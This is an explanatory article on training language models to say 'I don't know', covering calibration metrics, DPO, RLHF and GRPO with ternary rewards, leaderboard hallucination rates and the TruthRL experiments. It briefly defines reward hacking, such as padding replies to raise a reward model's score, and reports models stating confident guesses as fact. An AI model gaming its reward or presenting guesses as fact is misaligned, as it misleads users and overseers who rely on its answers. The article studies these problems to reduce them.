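# Training language models to say "I don't know": rewards for calibrated answers and training on synthetic hallucinations

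## What does it mean for a language model to abstain, hedge or be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer most questions fluently whether or not they have the facts, so a reader can't tell from the tone whether a date is correct or made up. Researchers have tried several ways to train models to decline a question or express uncertainty when the answer would probably be wrong. To understand their results, the reader needs precise definitions of hallucination, abstention, hedging and calibration.

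### The four terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for one researcher's birthday.

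Abstention means declining to give an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, illustrates it with a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A model that answers "28.0" has made an error, while one that says it can't be certain without checking a table has abstained.

Models also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups together three reasons for declining: nobody could answer the question as posed, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to give a correct answer, so its refusal is no evidence about its knowledge. Counting such refusals together with "I don't know" answers would overstate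 how often models detect gaps in their knowledge.

Hedging means giving an answer while marking doubt about it, either in words ("I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure") or as a number ("1912, 60% confident"). Unprompted hedges carry some information about whether an answer is wrong, but not enough to rely on. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The study counted phrases like "I think" and "might" as hedges, but not "likely" or "generally". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, though some of these contained one of the uncounted, weaker qualifiers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

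The line between hedging and abstention depends on who is grading. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) include "I am not sure" as an example of abstention. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, have the model write an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and they count every "unsure" as an abstention even though the model also gave an answer. Sadi and colleagues grade any reply that commits to a candidate answer on its content. A wrong guess followed by "I'm not sure" can therefore count as an abstention in one paper and an error in another. Replies can be misclassified even when there is a written rule. Sadi and colleagues found that their two raters had both been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they recoded 247 of 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

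Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast is 70%. Calibration doesn't measure how much the forecaster knows. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

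### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to leave the model's internal probabilities roughly calibrated. Those probabilities can be calibrated even if the model isn't right 90% of the time when it writes "I'm 90% sure."

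In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on curated questions paired with good answers. The model learns to answer in this format, so when asked for the capital of France, it replies Paris. The simplest way to teach abstention is to include questions the model gets wrong, with "I don't know" as the answer. But this fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate, without comparing good answers with bad ones.

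Preference optimization supplies that comparison. Annotators, or another model, look at two replies to the same prompt and mark one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$ it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

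Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both become less likely, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often drop, the rejected reply's by more. So training on a pair where "I don't know" is the chosen reply and an invented date is the rejected one does not guarantee that "I don't know" becomes more likely.

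Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than DPO and involves more steps. Developers use the preference pairs to train a second network, called a reward model, that gives any reply a single score. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The language model therefore learns from its own current output, whereas standard DPO uses replies collected beforehand. The weakness of RLHF is that the reward model only approximates what people want. If annotators happened to favour long replies, for example, the language model can raise its score by padding. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

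When a program can check the answer, developers can use that program instead of a learned reward model. Lambert and his co-workers named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024. In the simplest version, a reply that matches the answer key scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. The program can also detect "I don't know" and score it separately, which gives a ternary reward with different values for a correct answer, an abstention and an error.

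A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of replies to one question, and GRPO scores each reply against the rest of its group. The advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ the size of the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely, and a cap limits how far a single update can push.

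Suppose a group of four replies contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers, with rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, and GRPO slightly encourages the abstention. With a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the advantages are about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, so GRPO discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. GRPO also learns only from replies that appear in the group, so if the model never writes "I don't know" during training, rewarding it has no effect.

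Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the replies are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers leave the division out for that reason.

The last piece is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting version. It subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own replies. Suppose a model used to answer some question with "I don't know" 10% of the time and now does so 80% of the time. Counting only the choice between declining and answering, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14, which a large enough gain in reward from abstaining would outweigh. *DeepSeekMath* builds the penalty into GRPO, but it is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical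 GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it. Two experiments that both report using GRPO may therefore differ in how freely the model could drift from its starting version.

### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 35.

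| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (attempted ÷ all questions) | 90% | 65% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (right ÷ attempted) | 67% | 85% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 75% | 22% |

Accuracy on attempted questions can rise merely because a model attempts fewer of them, so Model B's much higher score doesn't by itself show that it is more reliable. A model that answers one question in a hundred and gets it right scores 100%. Reports of this accuracy should therefore include coverage, the share of questions the model attempts.

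Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does in the intended use. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an error loses L points. Model A then scores 60 − 30L and model B scores 55 − 10L, so they tie at L = 0.25. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets L = 0, which rewards guessing, and A wins by 60 to 55. At L = 1, B wins by 45 to 30. At L = 3, B scores 25 and A scores −30, which is worse than the zero A would get by abstaining on every question.

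Jackson and colleagues set L at 1 for their headline index, which runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, has since revised its benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

None of these counts shows whether model B declined questions it could have answered, a fault called over-abstention. Measuring it requires a second run in which the model must answer every question. The share it gets right in that run is its forced-answer accuracy. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. By default, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini hardly ever declined and got 20.6% right. When the models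 were told that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first run therefore didn't mean that it knew less. In the second run it attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about six more right, which suggests that most of its original abstentions were justified.

An and Xu use a method that takes less computation. They call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before the new training and "unknown" if it answered wrongly, and then check whether the retrained model answers the known questions and declines the unknown ones. This sets the knowledge boundary, the line between what a model can answer reliably and what it can't, from a single attempt per question, so a question the model got right by a lucky guess counts as known.

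The literature uses "hallucination rate" for three different fractions. OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues mean the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which is 30% for model A. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives model A a rate of 75%. For long answers, researchers may instead split the text into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and report the share that are false. A biography with 20 claims, 3 of them false, has a rate of 15%.

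The choice of denominator changes the hallucination rate a great deal. OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 75% of SimpleQA questions wrong and 24% right. Its hallucination rate would be 99% by Jackson and colleagues' formula, which counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would score 100%. The formula measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer. In Artificial Analysis' current results, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, is not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Those are Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

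### Scoring stated confidence

There are two common ways to grade the numerical confidence a model states with each answer. To compute calibration error, the grader sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

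Here are three ways to put confidence on the same 20 answers, 13 of them right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 25 points | 0.29 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.23 |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 40% on the other ten (four right) | 0 | 0.17 |

If a model reports 65% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time, it has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

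Neither calibration error nor the Brier score measures hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would also be perfect. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error. Both measures therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy. The Brier score could still be used as a training reward because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the model states its true probability of being right.

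## Why do trained models guess, and how often do they still do it?

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that models guess for two reasons. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward it for guessing. OpenAI released their paper in September 2025, and Kalai and colleagues published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four original authors work at OpenAI or used to.

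### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods in the training text, such as conspiracy theories. The proof excludes these by assuming that the training text contains no errors, and shows that a pretrained model will still make errors. It works by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of sorting statements into true and false.

Take all the plausible texts a model might write, and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of false ones. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. Now imagine a test made of single texts, each with the question "Is this valid?" Half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from $E$. The language model can take this test if we read its probabilities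 as answers: "valid" when it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, and "invalid" otherwise. Call the share it gets wrong $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

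The proof considers the two mistakes the classifier can make. The first is accepting a false text. That text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the sorting error. The second is rejecting valid texts. If $\delta$ is small, the model puts about as much probability on texts below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can take up only a little of that probability, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest must fall on false texts.

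For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is wrong for the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

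If the model always replied "I don't know" to this question, it would make no errors. But if the training distribution always gives a date here, the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so $\delta$ would equal 1 and the formula would no longer guarantee any errors. Hallucination therefore isn't inevitable. OpenAI's paper gives the example of a system with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Pretraining doesn't produce such a system because it pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Whenever $\delta$ is large, rescaling the probabilities that are above the threshold would improve the model's predictions.

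### Why facts that appear once matter

Kalai and colleagues next estimate how many facts the training text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species the collector caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated model should get at least about 20% of these birthday questions wrong.

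The exact result applies to facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing one doesn't help with another. Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with $\text{sr}$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 0, the guaranteed error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the formula guarantees no errors there, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

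Adding many "I don't know" replies to the training text would not fix this, because the formula already accounts for them. A calibrated model learns how often a given question gets that reply in the text, and that frequency is unrelated to whether the model has learned the answer.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Models can also miscount letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

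### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

RLHF and DPO, which are applied after pretraining, have reduced these errors. The second part of the argument is that models still guess because of how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. On 10,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guessed would score about 27 points, compared with zero for always abstaining, but it would state about 9,973 false birthdays. Web search doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to find an answer.

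Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is by examining ten benchmarks featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. The ten included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A poor reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

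This survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing comes from it. OpenAI says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers choose. A method that reduces errors looks worse if it also lowers accuracy. The effect is more direct when developers use the same right-or-wrong score as a reward in reinforcement learning, and researchers have found that reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often than it did before.

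Some leaderboards have since changed. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for errors, as one of the nine benchmarks in its main Intelligence Index. Its Decision Index uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. It also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

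### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence target $t$ and tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth, on average,

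$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Target $t$ | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two targets and abstain at the third. (The September 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2; the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) A tester can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

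Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including the American SAT at one time and several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated to the model and built into mainstream benchmarks, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests. They want it stated because the right penalty depends on the use. Inventing an acronym's expansion does little harm, but inventing a lift's capacity limit could be dangerous. Stating the penalty also lets a single model do well at every penalty level by changing how often it abstains. When the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on the level the tester chose, as with models A and B in the previous section.

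They tried this on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The scores below run from the ordinary answers to the safeguarded ones:

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
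|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score when the scoring deducts a point for each error. Most of this improvement comes from the penalty itself rather than from telling the models about it. When the models weren't told, the safeguard still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty raised the score of GPT-5's ordinary answers from 0.05 to 0.18.

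Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the model is told that errors carry no penalty, but this comparison is less convincing. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so they replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains, one or two points out of 100, come from having a second try.

The results also show that stating a penalty doesn't make models abstain enough. The models nearly always abstained more as the target rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' ordinary answers scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The next section covers other cases where a penalty in the prompt produces too little abstention.

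There are other reasons to doubt that this remedy would be enough. None of these experiments involved training a model, so they don't test whether changing the benchmarks would lead to models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to obey "answer only if you are 75% sure" and still guess when a user doesn't set a target. The scoring also treats every answer as right, wrong or absent, so it ignores hedged answers and doesn't distinguish small mistakes from serious ones.

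### How often leading models guess

In 2025, OpenAI reported SimpleQA results for o4-mini and a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

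AA-Omniscience allows a wider comparison. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write questions from authoritative sources in 42 subjects, including law, health and software engineering, and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

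The index's penalty of one point per error corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, though the prompt doesn't give the model a number. Partially correct replies neither earn nor lose points. The hallucination rate is again wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. The first results, from November 2025, show why the rate needs to be read together with accuracy. The last two columns follow from the other figures, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, whose rate follows from its index:

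| Model (2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed much less often than Grok 4 but had a lower index because it was less accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, took first place with an index of 13 despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this result mainly to the model's accuracy.

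A year later, the leading models range from almost never guessing to guessing more than half the time. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
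|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October 2026 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this benchmark in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2, despite a hallucination rate of 59%. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a leading score of 67 on the current Artificial Analysis page, which implies that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. So the model with the best score guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, and it leads because there are few such questions. Its lead also depends on the size of the penalty for errors. With a confidence target of 0.9, each error would lose 9 points, and the same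 answers would score about −29, which is worse than declining every question.

Very small models can have low rates too. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), while leading models can have hundreds of times as many. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge each question separately. A model can therefore have a low rate because it knows a lot and judges well when to answer, or because it declines nearly every question.

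Comparisons over time need care because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. On the older set, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but the new questions may account for part of the difference, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's models have got worse. Google's rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which is far too large a drop for the new questions to be a likely explanation.

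Training on the benchmark's questions doesn't seem to explain the scores either. Artificial Analysis (2025) made 600 of the original 6,000 questions public, so developers could have trained on them. If they had, their models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models tested on version 1.1, scores were on average 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

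Developers' own hallucination rates may not measure the same thing as Artificial Analysis's. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its announcement of the model, then changed it to 2% on launch day. OpenAI also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the performance users would get. Neither figure for GPT-6 Astra is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis.

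### What developers say about the training

Developers have said little about the training behind these differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description general enough to fit almost any of the methods in the following sections. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify the rewards or training examples used to achieve this. Google didn't disclose its training methods for Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the successor model's gain on the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations, which describes its behaviour rather than its training.

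The scores don't show which training method produced them. Google might have reached 4% by rewarding abstention, by fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", or in some other way. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high effort, but 4% at medium effort on the current leaderboard. To find out what a particular reward or set of examples does, researchers have to train models themselves and compare them with the versions they started from.

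## How should a reward price correct answers, errors and "I don't know"?

The simplest ternary reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, so λ is the only number to choose. Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence threshold and work out the penalty. Working the other way, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is more than an abstention earns exactly when

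$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 83% when λ is 5 and 91% when λ is 10.

Some researchers instead keep the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, $r$. The average reward for answering is then $2p-1$, so answering scores higher than abstaining when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$. A reward of half a point for "I don't know" gives a threshold of 75%, the same as λ = 3.

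The formula assumes that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right and that it maximizes its average reward. Training guarantees neither, so the formula describes the target behaviour, and only experiments can show how close a model gets to it.

### What GRPO does with the reward

In the first section's group of four replies, with one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers, raising λ from 1 to 5 strengthens the push towards abstaining:

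| Reply | Binary reward | Ternary, λ = 1 | Ternary, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.17 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.81 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

At λ = 1, abstaining has an advantage of +0.30, while the three attempts average −0.10. This is consistent with the 50% threshold, because the model got only one of the three attempts right.

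The same ternary reward can also discourage abstention. An "I don't know" gets an advantage of −1.73 if the other three answers in its group are right and +1.73 if they are all wrong, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the model should decline.

### A penalty of one point

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the ternary reward with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets they hadn't trained on: NaturalQuestions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents in the prompt, and a larger language model graded the answers.

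The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had failed, and RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching refusals. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt allows "I don't know" | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
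| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 62% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The ternary reward cut errors by more than half while accuracy rose by almost eight points. The binary reward raised accuracy further, so the abstentions didn't cause the gain. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary reward, and the error rate was 20.1 points lower. The binary version is therefore better only if the harm from an error is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct answer.

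Without retrieval, the ternary reward lowered accuracy. Averaged over the four test sets, Llama's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and its error rate from 53.1% to 20.5%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its error rate from 61.4% to 12.9%. With the binary reward, Llama reached 36.7% accuracy on the same tests and Qwen reached 28.6%. Retrieval probably makes a difference because training can teach a model to read documents better, but a few hundred training questions add little to what it remembers.

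MuSiQue was the hardest test set, and after ternary training both models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on it, with or without retrieval. Llama without retrieval got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong. With one point gained per correct answer and one lost per error, it would have scored better by declining every question, so the 50% threshold it learned on CRAG didn't fully carry over to MuSiQue.

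Wei and colleagues also looked at the CRAG questions that almost no method got right. After ternary training, Llama declined 84.5% of these and got 15.5% wrong, while the versions trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that the model declines more when it lacks the answer, but it can't rule out over-abstention, because a model that declined everything would do even better on these questions. CRAG's comparison questions ("Which is larger, A or B?") are more informative. On these, the error rate fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

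After the training, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The model declined to answer only 2.7% of the problems, compared with 91.3% for the R-Tuning model.

To check whether abstaining should earn exactly 0, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions of Llama:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
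|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 is best, but it ranks the models by accuracy minus error rate, which assumes that λ is 1. If λ is 3, the version with a reward of +0.5 does better, scoring 3.1 against −1.6 for the version with a reward of 0. The experiment shows that changing the reward shifts the model's behavior in the expected direction, but it can't show which reward is right.

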